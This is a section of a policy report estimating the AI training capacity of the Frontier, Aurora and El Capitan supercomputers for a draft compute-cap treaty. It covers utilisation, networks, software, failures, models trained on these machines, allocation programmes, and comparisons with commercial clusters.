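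*AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 40-billion-parameter weather model, rather than a language model, on 10,080 nodes, or 95 per cent of Aurora. The run sustained 10.21 exaFLOP/s, more than seven times the AxoNN record on Frontier and 88 per cent of Aurora's score on the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP. *AERIS* reports a utilisation of 38.4 per cent, based on a peak of 458 trillion FLOP/s per accelerator. Against Intel's nominal rating of about 839 trillion, utilisation is 20 per cent. The lower peak is probably nearer to what the chips can sustain within their power limits. However, the estimate that Aurora equals 54,000 H100s uses the higher peak, so it should be paired with the 20 per cent figure.

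A language model would probably reach a lower share of peak than AERIS did, because its batches would give the machine less work between updates. AERIS treats each pixel of a global weather map roughly as a language model treats a token, and one map has about a million pixels. With 1,960 maps in a batch, Aurora processed some 2 billion pixels between updates, over a hundred times the number of tokens in a typical large batch of text. The share of peak fell to 24 per cent, by the paper's own measure, when the team cut the batch to 260 maps and used an 80-billion-parameter model on somewhat fewer nodes.

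No language-model scaling result for El Capitan, or for its smaller sibling Tuolumne, appears to be public. The closest evidence comes from *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), which describes pretraining a model on 12 trillion tokens with the MI300X, a close relative of El Capitan's MI300A. The paper calls the MI300X ready for frontier-scale training, but the cluster it describes had a different network from El Capitan's.

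The best comparison for the network is Alps, a Swiss supercomputer that uses Slingshot, the same Hewlett Packard Enterprise network as the three American machines. Its Nvidia H100s have almost the same 16-bit peak as the MI300A. Singh and colleagues obtained 31 per cent of peak on 1,024 of these chips and 23 per cent on 6,144. At 25 per cent of peak, El Capitan would train at about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s, more than twice Frontier's best plausible speed. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the utilisation comes from a much smaller machine with another maker's chips and software.

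### Network bandwidth

Each Slingshot link carries 25 gigabytes per second in each direction. Frontier has four links per node, one for each accelerator, and Aurora has eight per node for six accelerators. *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (2025) reports nearly 85,000 network cards and 5,600 switches in Aurora's network, the largest of its kind. A standard commercial server with eight H100s has a link of 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, twice Frontier's bandwidth per accelerator.

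The relevant measure for training is how much data a chip can exchange relative to how fast it calculates. Frontier's chips rank higher on this measure than the commercial server's because they calculate more slowly.

| | Network per accelerator (GB/s) | Network per petaFLOP/s of 16-bit peak (GB/s) | AxoNN's share of peak on 4,096 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter (Nvidia A100) | 25 | 80 | 48.5% |
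| Frontier (AMD MI250X) | 25 | 65 | 36.3% |
| Commercial server (Nvidia H100) | 50 | 51 | not tested |
| Aurora (Intel Max) | 33 | 40 | not tested |
| Alps (Nvidia H100) | 25 | 25 | 27.0% |

Perlmutter is an older Energy Department machine in California. The three machines that ran AxoNN all use Slingshot networks, and those with more network bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed reached a larger share of their peak throughput. Alps has the lowest ratio of the three, and El Capitan's would be about as low if it also has one 25-gigabyte-per-second link per accelerator.

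The pattern is suggestive, but differences between the chips could also explain it. Singh and colleagues measured how fast a single chip could multiply large matrices without using the network. An A100 reached 90 per cent of its advertised peak and a Frontier die only 65 per cent, while Nvidia's guide gives 82 per cent for the H100 in Alps. Relative to these practical limits, AxoNN obtained 54 per cent on Perlmutter, 56 per cent on Frontier and 33 per cent on Alps. So at this scale Frontier's shortfall against Perlmutter comes from the chip and its mathematical software, while the network remains a plausible explanation for the shortfall on Alps.

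Frontier's links within each node are a clearer weakness. The two dies of one accelerator can exchange 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, and dies in different accelerators can exchange about half that at best. In a commercial server with eight H100s, each H100 can exchange 450 gigabytes per second in each direction with the others. Tensor parallelism depends on these links, so developers training models on Frontier have to rely more on methods that leave processors idle or add traffic between nodes.

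Commercial developers have achieved a higher share of peak throughput on large clusters. Singh and colleagues list a MegaScale run that reached 55 per cent on 12,288 A100s and a Google test that reached 45 per cent on more than 50,000 of its own chips. Lockwood concluded from the 384-node test that Slingshot was as good for training as InfiniBand, the usual network in Nvidia clusters. The test supports that conclusion for 384 nodes, but the comparison looks much less favourable to Slingshot at 4,096 nodes, where AxoNN lost almost half its efficiency.

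### Software for AMD and Intel chips

Most training software is written for Nvidia hardware. To run a standard package on Frontier, Dash and colleagues had to translate its Nvidia-specific code, disable a feature that compiled parts of the program as it ran, and work with AMD to obtain versions of essential libraries for its hardware. One of these, a faster routine for a language model's attention step, raised throughput by up to 30 per cent.

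Even a working library can run some operations very slowly. In AxoNN's 320-billion-parameter model, one type of matrix multiplication ran at 6 per cent of peak on Frontier, while the others reached 55 per cent, because AMD's library handled the order in which the numbers were stored badly. Singh and colleagues made their software time each multiplication in three arrangements during the first batch and keep the fastest, which cut the total calculation time per batch from 30 seconds to 13.

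Aurora has similar problems. Vooturi and colleagues found it quicker to send every token to every tile in a group than to send each one only where it was needed, apparently because Intel's communication library handled the regular pattern much better. Their own routines for mixture-of-experts models sped up training by a factor of 1.35 to 1.71. All traffic between Aurora's nodes passes through the CPUs, because the network cards are attached to them. Hatanpää and colleagues made use of this by having the CPUs handle communication while the accelerators kept calculating. The same method caused hangs and deadlocks on LUMI, a Finnish machine with the same type of accelerator as Frontier.

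Software will probably keep improving, at least for AMD, whose newer chips have commercial customers. El Capitan should benefit because it also uses AMD's programming environment, though its shared memory needs separate attention. *SOLANET* (2026), a study of data-search software on the MI300A, reports that memory speed can vary significantly with how a program reserves memory and which processor uses it first. For a treaty, a utilisation measured in 2023 is therefore not a ceiling, because a machine's effective training speed can rise by half or more without any hardware change that an inspector could see.

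### Failures in long runs

A ten-step test provides almost no information about breakdowns. Because the nodes work in sync, one broken node usually stops the whole job. The operators then replace the node, reload the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and everything else needed to resume) and repeat the work done since it was saved.

Vooturi and colleagues describe what they had to build for this on Aurora. Their software reserves spare nodes and restarts automatically when a node dies. It also checks for nodes that keep running but produce invalid numbers, which would otherwise spread through the model and ruin the checkpoints. It keeps two checkpoints and overwrites the older one, in case a failure occurs during saving. The paper gives no failure rates, so the cost of breakdowns has to be estimated:

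share of time lost ≈ (half the checkpoint interval + restart time) ÷ time between failures.

Suppose that each node fails once in five years on average, the software saves every hour, and a restart takes half an hour. Each failure then wastes about an hour. With 384 nodes, the number used in the trillion-parameter test, a failure would occur every five days and waste less than 1 per cent of the running time. With all 9,408 nodes, a failure would occur every 4.7 hours and the loss would be about 21 per cent, which would stretch the 300-day run to about 380 days. Saving every ten minutes and restarting in ten would reduce the loss to about 5 per cent, if the storage system could write terabytes of data that often without slowing the training.

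## Models trained on the machines

Researchers have finished training several language models on Frontier and Aurora, all small by commercial standards. The largest run appears to be Huginn, which took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP on Frontier. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, about six times that amount. The much larger models that press reports associate with these machines, such as the trillion-parameter model on Frontier, were trained for only a few steps to test speed.

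A completed training run processes all its planned text and produces a usable model. Researchers also do short experiments on existing models, which can sound much larger than they are because someone else has already trained the models' hundreds of billions of parameters.

| Model | Machine | Nodes | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatGPT (larger size) | Frontier | 32 | 6.7 billion | 15 billion | 6 × 10^20 | Open model for materials science |
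| FORGE (largest size) | Frontier | not stated | 26 billion | 257 billion | 4 × 10^22 | Open model for general science |
| AstroSage-70B | Frontier | 256 | 70 billion | not stated | 4 × 10^22, added to Meta's model | 89.0% on astronomy questions |
| Huginn | Frontier | 512 | 3.5 billion | 795 billion | 1.7 × 10^23 | Roughly level with an early 7-billion-parameter open model |
| AuroraGPT-7B | Aurora | 64 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Pretrained model for Aurora users |
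| AuroraGPT-2B | Aurora | 256 and 520 | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 per run | Stable training at both node counts |
| Experiment on Llama 3.1 405B | Frontier | 16 | 405 billion | about 26 million | 6 × 10^19 | Measurement of memorisation, no finished model |

Intel staff have also finished two small mixture-of-experts models on Aurora, as part of the scaling work described in the previous section.

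### Estimating the size of a run

The simplest estimate uses the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Foreman (2025), in *AuroraGPT*, a talk by a member of Argonne's training team, shows the training curve of a 7-billion-parameter model over 2 trillion tokens:

6 × 7 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

The run used 64 nodes, or 0.6 per cent of Aurora. At 20 per cent of Intel's nominal rating, which the weather model AERIS reached on nearly the whole machine, the run would have taken about 15 days. The draft treaty would require approval and monitoring for a run of this size, but the run would barely show in Aurora's total power use or workload.

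An inspector with access to job records can make a second estimate by multiplying the speed per chip by the number of chips and the running time. For the larger MatGPT model, the reported speed and running time give 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about twice the figure in the table. The gap is the same for the smaller model. Either a second pass over the training text or a different way of counting operations would explain it.

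For Huginn, the two estimates differ by a factor of ten. Most language models send each token through their layers once, but Huginn sends it through one block of layers repeatedly, 32 times on average during training, before predicting the next token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built it for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) to test whether a small model could improve its answers by repeating this step more often. The rule of thumb gives only 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, because it assumes the run uses each parameter once per token. The measured speed gives 1.7 × 10^23. Geiping and colleagues say training took nearly as much computation as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would have needed, which supports the higher figure. A cap that defined a run's size as 6 × parameters × tokens would miss about nine-tenths of Huginn's training computation.

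### Finished language models on Frontier

*Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (Yin, Bose and colleagues, 2024) describes MatGPT, a modest scientific project to compare two common model designs on the same text, drawn from 26.5 million abstracts and 300,000 full papers. The team trained six models. Training at the larger size took 16.5 hours on 32 nodes and used less than a megawatt-hour of electricity.

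The team then used MatGPT to help another program predict a material's band gap, which largely determines how well the material conducts electricity. MatGPT turned each chemical formula into a list of numbers, and the program combined these with data on the material's structure. The average error was 8 per cent lower than with the structure alone. Work of this kind would stay well below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

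FORGE, an earlier Oak Ridge project, was much larger. The abstract of *FORGE* describes open models with up to 26 billion parameters, trained on 257 billion tokens from over 200 million scientific articles. If the largest model was trained on all of that text, its training took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility later turned FORGE into a benchmark for buying its next supercomputer, whose rules require training on all 257 billion tokens. Oak Ridge therefore treats language-model training as part of its future machines' workload.

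Huginn is the best evidence of what an outside team can do with a large allocation. Most of the team was at the University of Maryland, and two members were at Lawrence Livermore. They trained the model on 512 nodes in 21 sessions of up to 12 hours, mostly in early December 2024, and saved it between sessions. At the reported rate of 1 to 1.2 million tokens per second, training on 795 billion tokens would have taken about 200 hours, or roughly 100,000 node-hours.

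The first two attempts failed. In the first, the model soon represented every token in a text the same way and stopped improving. In the second, it learned to ignore the repeated block, so extra repetitions didn't help. The team had tested the design on small models but found these problems only at full scale. A laboratory attempting its first very large run should expect similar failures, which an estimate based on one successful run leaves out.

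Huginn's results were respectable for its size. It correctly answered up to 42 per cent of a standard set of school mathematics problems, while OLMo-2, a later open model with 7 billion parameters and five times as much training text, reached 66 per cent. Geiping and colleagues describe their training text as tiny compared with the datasets used for industrial models. They also had enough computing time for only one large run, so they couldn't test different mixtures of text.

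De Haan, Ting and colleagues made AstroSage-70B by continuing the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on about 250,000 astronomy preprints, along with textbooks, encyclopaedia articles and some general web text to keep it from forgetting ordinary language (*AstroMLab 4*, 2025). They then fine-tuned it to answer questions and reason step by step. The two stages took about 211,000 GPU-hours at roughly 50 trillion FLOP/s per die. That is 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP if a GPU-hour means an hour on one die, or twice that if it means an hour on a whole accelerator. AstroLLaMA-2-70B, an earlier model from the same series of projects, also used Frontier nodes, according to *AstroMLab 2* (2024).

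AstroSage scored 89.0 per cent on 3,846 multiple-choice astronomy questions. The original Llama scored 82.5 per cent, and GPT-5.2, a much larger commercial model from OpenAI, scored 89.4. The questions mostly test recall of facts, and in the talk *AuroraGPT*, Thakur (2025), another Argonne researcher, calls the benchmark "almost/probably saturated", meaning that good models' scores are too close together to distinguish them. The results therefore don't show that AstroSage rivals GPT-5.2 in general.

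AstroSage was trained on Frontier, starting from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta says it trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 6 × 10^24 FLOP for that version. The training on Frontier added less than 1 per cent, so AstroSage would stay far below 10^24 FLOP unless a treaty also counted Meta's training.

### The 405-billion-parameter experiment

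The same problem is more extreme for the largest model fine-tuned on Frontier. Singh and colleagues mention this work in the abstract of their paper on training software. The work examined how readily language models memorise their training text. Such memorisation can expose private or copyrighted material.

The team placed Wikipedia articles in four groups of 200. They trained models of different sizes on three of the groups, showing them the articles once, four times or six times, and kept the fourth group as a control. Then they gave each model the start of an article and checked whether it could reproduce the last 50 tokens exactly. Models with up to 13 billion parameters memorised less than 1 per cent of the articles on average. After six passes, two 70-billion-parameter models had memorised 47 and 67 per cent. The 405-billion-parameter model could reproduce more than 10 per cent of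 the control articles before the experiment began.

Training lasted 100 steps with 128 samples each. At about 2,048 tokens per sample, the largest model processed some 26 million tokens, using about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen Frontier nodes could do that in a few hours. Meta had used nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train the original model. If a treaty counted that compute too, this run would be the largest in the table instead of the smallest.

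The experiment shows that a small part of Frontier can hold and modify a model that the machine's operators could not easily have trained from scratch. If the cap's drafters are worried about dangerous modifications to published models, machine size matters much less than it does for pretraining.

### AuroraGPT and the trillion-parameter goal

In May 2023 Intel announced that it would work with Argonne on science models with up to a trillion parameters. The project that followed, AuroraGPT, has progressed more gradually. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* describes plans for models ranging from 8 billion parameters to 400 billion or more, each trained on about 2 trillion tokens. In September 2025, Thakur listed 7 billion and then 70 billion parameters as the next steps. Foreman's talk three months later showed completed training only for models with 2 billion and 7 billion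 parameters.

A trillion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 140 times as much as AuroraGPT-7B. A model of that size would more usually get 20 trillion tokens, which raises the ratio to about 1,400. Training a 7-billion-parameter model successfully does not prove that the same software would work at a trillion parameters.

Most of the work so far has gone into making training possible on a new machine. The Argonne team modified the internal dimensions of a Llama 3 design to suit Intel's chips and dealt with unstable early runs. Indexing 2 trillion tokens at first took an hour, which slowed debugging, but the team cut this to two minutes by spreading the work over many processors. The remaining difficulties Foreman lists include the stability of the whole system, network performance and a file system that other users can disrupt. A commercial developer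 with its own cluster would not have unrelated simulations disrupting its file system.

Post-training has also begun. Thakur's list of models that Argonne offers to its researchers includes four versions of AuroraGPT, apparently fine-tuned by several methods, judging by their names. These are working tools for a laboratory, and neither talk includes evidence that they compete with leading commercial models.

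No larger AuroraGPT model seems to have followed in 2026. The Energy Department's most visible new language-model project that year was Genesis-Science-1, which the company Arcee AI is to train.

### El Capitan and Tuolumne

The papers and talks described here do not link any finished language model to El Capitan or its unclassified sister, Tuolumne. This is weak evidence that no such model exists for El Capitan, because its operators planned from the start to study language models for national security and would have little reason to publish one trained on classified data. A model trained on Tuolumne would be more likely to appear in the open literature.

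The absence is also weak evidence of a lack of skill, because two Lawrence Livermore staff members helped to pretrain the language model Huginn on AMD chips similar to the laboratory's own. An inspector would need El Capitan's job records to find out whether anyone has pretrained a language model on it.

### Weather, climate and protein models

Some of the largest AI runs on these machines are for weather and climate models rather than language models. The weather model AERIS learns from four decades of global weather records and generates many possible forecasts from one starting point. Foreman says it beats the leading conventional ensemble (a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions) at medium-range forecasting, and that its forecasts stay stable for up to 90 days. Oak Ridge has a comparable climate model, ORBIT, which its developers scaled to 113 billion parameters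 on Frontier.

A weather model can't write software or plan a cyberattack, but its training uses the same kind of arithmetic as a chatbot's. At the 10.21 exaFLOP/s that the weather model AERIS sustained, Aurora would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 27 hours. A cap on all AI training could therefore prohibit a weather model long before any language model at the laboratory approached the limit.

Protein models would make it hard to limit the cap to language models. MProt-DPO, which Argonne researchers tested on about 3,200 Aurora nodes, designs proteins and has versions with 3.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. DPO stands for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. AuroraGPT's post-training team uses the same method for conversation. Biology models could also be dangerous even if they can't hold a conversation, so a narrow use would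 not always be a good reason to exempt a model.

### How much machine time a larger run would need

Huginn's training run achieved about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per Frontier node-hour. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 600,000 node-hours and a run of 10^25 about 6 million. If all 9,408 nodes worked all year, Frontier would provide about 82 million node-hours. The facility divides its node-hours among three programmes, so each programme's share can be compared with what a single run would need.

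| Programme | Who decides | Share of Frontier | Node-hours per year (million) | Part needed for 10^24 FLOP | Part needed for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Annual open competition | 60% | 49 | 1.2% | 12% |
| ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge | Energy Department, for its own priorities | up to 30% | 25 | 2.4% | 24% |
| Director's discretion | Laboratory management | 10% | 8 | 7% | 73% |

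Real totals are lower because of maintenance and failures. Even so, a run of 10^24 FLOP would fit within an ordinary large project. If INCITE divided its Frontier time equally among 50 projects, each would receive about a million node-hours, enough for a run of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need an eighth of INCITE's Frontier time, which would be hard to justify to reviewers who also have to allocate time to physics, chemistry and climate research.

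The director's share is the smallest of the three, but it deserves particular attention from an inspector because the laboratory can assign it without an outside competition and 7 per cent of it would cover a run of 10^24 FLOP. Aurora's nodes are faster, so the same run would take fewer node-hours there, about 280,000 at 20 per cent of nominal peak, or 0.3 per cent of the machine's year.

These programmes also affect how training proceeds. Huginn's developers trained it in sessions of at most 12 hours, adding more as time became available. They used a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the model, partly so that they didn't have to fix the length of the run in advance. Frequent stops are inconvenient, but training can resume from a saved model. A limit on the length of each job would therefore do little to prevent a large run unless inspectors also linked successive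 jobs to the same model.

Computing time and money can come from different places. AuroraGPT, for example, receives internal research funds that Argonne controls. The Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science that began in November 2025, is another source. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, the Energy Department has announced 278 team awards that give access to AI models and high-performance computing, among other resources. An inspector who checked only the three traditional programmes might miss some of the training.

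### Data, staff and experience

The laboratories have access to enough text for a training run above 10^24 FLOP, but scientific papers alone would not be enough. Yin and colleagues cite a common guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter, by which FORGE's 257 billion tokens would suit a model with about 13 billion parameters. Training that model would need only 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Larger runs need general text from the web. One public collection on Thakur's list has 2 trillion tokens, enough for a model with 100 billion parameters and a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. According to Foreman, the project aims for more than 20 trillion tokens of scientific text and structured data, enough for a model with a trillion parameters.

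Much of the laboratories' own data is not yet in a form that a language model can use. Thakur describes software that reads scientific PDFs and removes duplicates from collections of hundreds of millions of documents. Copyright restricts the use of some of these papers. Experimental results also have to be turned into text. The team tried inserting database entries into fixed sentences, but the output was so repetitive that a model would memorise it, so they now use language models to write fuller descriptions.

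Post-training is a more serious gap. It requires many examples of good answers to scientific questions, and Thakur says the project must collect more of them. In one such effort, in February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on difficult problems. They produced more than 2,800 problems and assessed over 15,000 responses, partly to help those companies improve their models.

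Published data and models can fill some of this gap. The largest part of AstroSage's fine-tuning data came from Nvidia, and de Haan and colleagues made the final model by averaging their model's parameters with those of Meta's chat version, which received a weight of 15 per cent. A laboratory can therefore post-train a capable model without a large staff, as long as companies keep releasing data and models. An agreement that restricted such releases would also make it harder for the laboratories to train models quickly.

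The teams are small. Foreman names 18 people who lead parts of AuroraGPT, including two for training and two for post-training. Other staff work under them, and some of the leaders probably have other duties. The teams are good at running thousands of chips at once and adapting software to unfamiliar hardware. They have much less experience with the long series of increasingly large runs that commercial developers use to learn which data and settings work.

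According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company will find the computing capacity for Genesis-Science-1, prepare the training data, and carry out pretraining and post-training. Laboratory scientists will supply reviewed data, design research tasks and judge the results. Arcee says it has already built a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, far larger than any AuroraGPT model shown so far. The department can also get advanced AI through the Genesis platform, which gives participating institutions access to leading models without separate purchases.

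Arcee's announcement does not name the machine that will train Genesis-Science-1. If the company uses commercial hardware, the pretraining will not need an exemption for a national laboratory. Later versions might need one, because the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) has invited teams to adapt the model to particular scientific fields, and the laboratories could do that work on Frontier or Aurora.

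## How long the machines would need to match frontier training runs

Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 30 per cent utilisation, Frontier could repeat that run in about eight weeks, and Aurora or El Capitan in two to three. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 24 times as much computation. It would occupy Aurora for a year, El Capitan for over 14 months and Frontier for nearly four years. Both totals are estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the growth of AI. The times come from

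time = run FLOP ÷ (peak throughput × utilisation).

For GPT-4 on Frontier, this gives 2.1 × 10^25 ÷ (1.44 × 10^19 × 0.30) = 4.9 × 10^6 seconds, or 56 days.

| Run | Utilisation | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023), 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 15% | 112 days | 30 days | 37 days |
| | 30% | 56 days | 15 days | 19 days |
| | 40% | 42 days | 11 days | 14 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024), 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 15% | 203 days | 55 days | 67 days |
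| | 30% | 102 days | 27 days | 34 days |
| | 40% | 76 days | 21 days | 25 days |
| Grok 4 (2025), 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 15% | 7.3 years | 2.0 years | 2.4 years |
| | 30% | 3.7 years | 1.0 year | 1.2 years |
| | 40% | 2.7 years | 0.7 years | 0.9 years |

Utilisation would probably differ across the three machines. The Huginn training run reached about 30 per cent on 512 Frontier nodes, but the test on 44 per cent of the machine reached only about 16 per cent, excluding repeated arithmetic. The 15 per cent row is therefore the better guide for a run on all of Frontier. Aurora reached 20 per cent of its nominal peak with a weather model, and 25 per cent is a reasonable guess for El Capitan. At those rates, Aurora and El Capitan would each need about 23 days to match GPT-4's training run and about a year and a half to match Grok 4's. Breakdowns might add 5 to 20 per cent to these times.

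The times also hold only if the machine runs nothing else. Fifty-six days is 15 per cent of Frontier's year, more than the laboratory director can allocate without outside approval.

The times in the table also leave out experiments. Epoch AI counts only a model's final training run, and developers do a great deal of computing before they start it. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to be sure of the algorithm before committing to a large run. A laboratory could skip much of this work by copying a published recipe, but if it had to find its own, it would need considerably more machine time than the table shows.

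### Where the estimates of run size come from

Most commercial developers do not publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders have to estimate it. Where a developer gives the number of parameters and the amount of training text, Epoch AI applies the 6-FLOP rule. Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, and Epoch rates its estimate for that model as high-precision. Epoch based its GPT-4 estimate on the training hardware and the length of the run, which is equivalent to solving the formula above for run FLOP, and rates it as low-precision.

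If neither kind of information is available, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question. To test the method, Epoch hid the known compute of several models and tried to estimate it. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was 4.6 times too high.

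Training compute can also be estimated from cost. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch derives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. At 30 per cent utilisation, Aurora would need 8 days for the low figure and 72 for the high one. Uncertainty about the compute used to train such a model affects these times more than uncertainty about Aurora's performance.

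### Models released in 2026

No leading model released in 2026 appears to have a documented public estimate of its training FLOP. As of September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

OpenAI has disclosed part of the calculation for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the model's training was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The article also describes the 100,000 as server racks, but this must be a mistake, because each rack holds 72 GPUs and the total would be 7.2 million.

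The GPUs are Nvidia Blackwells, each with a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 quadrillion FLOP/s, so 100,000 of them have a peak of 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At equal utilisation, Aurora would need nearly five months to match one month on those GPUs, El Capitan nearly six and Frontier 17. The length of the run is unknown, but 90 days at 30 per cent utilisation would total 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's training. Using 8-bit arithmetic could double that total.

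Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run one year after Grok 4 would use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take Aurora five years at 30 per cent utilisation. But growth has not been steady. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and expected the company to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

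### The largest commercial clusters

The three laboratory machines together have less than a tenth of the AI throughput of the largest commercial site. Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. The table also includes a large Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It shows how long each machine or site would need for a training run the size of Grok 4's if it used every chip at 30 per cent utilisation.

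| Site | Power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 13 days |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 19 days |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 24 days |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 25 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 25 days |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 | 241 days |
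| Aurora | 39 | 54,000 | 361 days |
| El Capitan | 30 | 44,200 | 442 days |
| Frontier | 25 | 14,600 | 1,338 days |

The power figures for the commercial sites are capacities, while those for the laboratory machines were measured during the HPL benchmark. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The ranking also changes quickly. In early November that page still listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Owners often divide a site among several jobs and customers, so a real run would usually take longer than the table shows.

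The laboratories' machines fell behind commercial sites only recently. By unconfirmed accounts, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which would have had roughly half of Frontier's peak throughput. In September 2024 the largest commercial site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Lawrence Livermore unveiled El Capitan two months later with 44 per cent of that capacity. The capacity of the largest commercial site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and El Capitan now has 3 per cent of Colossus 2's throughput. Epoch expects a Meta site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, and El Capitan would have about 1 per cent of that.

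Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit arithmetic, whereas the table's figures for the three laboratory machines use 16-bit. The choice makes no difference for most recent chips, but it does for the older ones in Frontier. Epoch's *AI Chip Owners* uses the 16-bit speed for chips without an 8-bit mode, which would halve Frontier's figure. Aurora's would also halve, unless its 8-bit integer mode counts. By Epoch's definition, the three machines together would equal 5 to 7 per cent of Colossus 2, compared with 8 per cent in 16-bit terms.

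### The world stock of AI chips

The usual figure for the world stock of AI computing is 20.2 million H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, mistakenly treats it as a number of chips. Epoch's own analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, compares 5.2 million operational H100-equivalents at the sites it tracks with "20.2 million sold through 2025". An Epoch newsletter, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, gives the total as roughly 20 million, of which about 16 million were probably in operation.

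The difference between chips and H100-equivalents matters because inspectors have to find physical chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips have no traceable owner, but the unit should be H100-equivalents. A million H100-equivalents could be several hundred thousand recent chips or a larger number of old ones.

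Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan together have about 113,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025. Most of Epoch's sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which would leave the share below 1 per cent.

The three machines' share is lower today. The peak 8-bit throughput of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT about Epoch's research. If that pace held through the second half of the year, the stock would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and the machines' share would fall to 0.2 per cent. An exemption for these machines alone would hardly change the balance of computing power between the United States and China, because 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since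 2022 has already gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Falling compute for the same capability

A developer starting today would need less computation than OpenAI did to build a model as good as GPT-4, because better designs, cleaner data and improved training methods let a model learn more from each operation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares models from 2012 to 2023 and estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table extends those rates from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to December 2026.

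| Compute needed halves every | Yearly reduction | Compute for GPT-4's level now | Time on Frontier at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 days |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 27 hours |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.6 hours |

The range is too wide to base a treaty on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also questions whether any single rate applies to training runs of every size. The earlier study implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements in small training runs and added others from the literature, but could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. They attribute most of the rest to the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over older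 designs grows with the size of the run. GPT-4 was already a transformer, so efficiency may have improved more slowly since then than the rate in the table's middle row.

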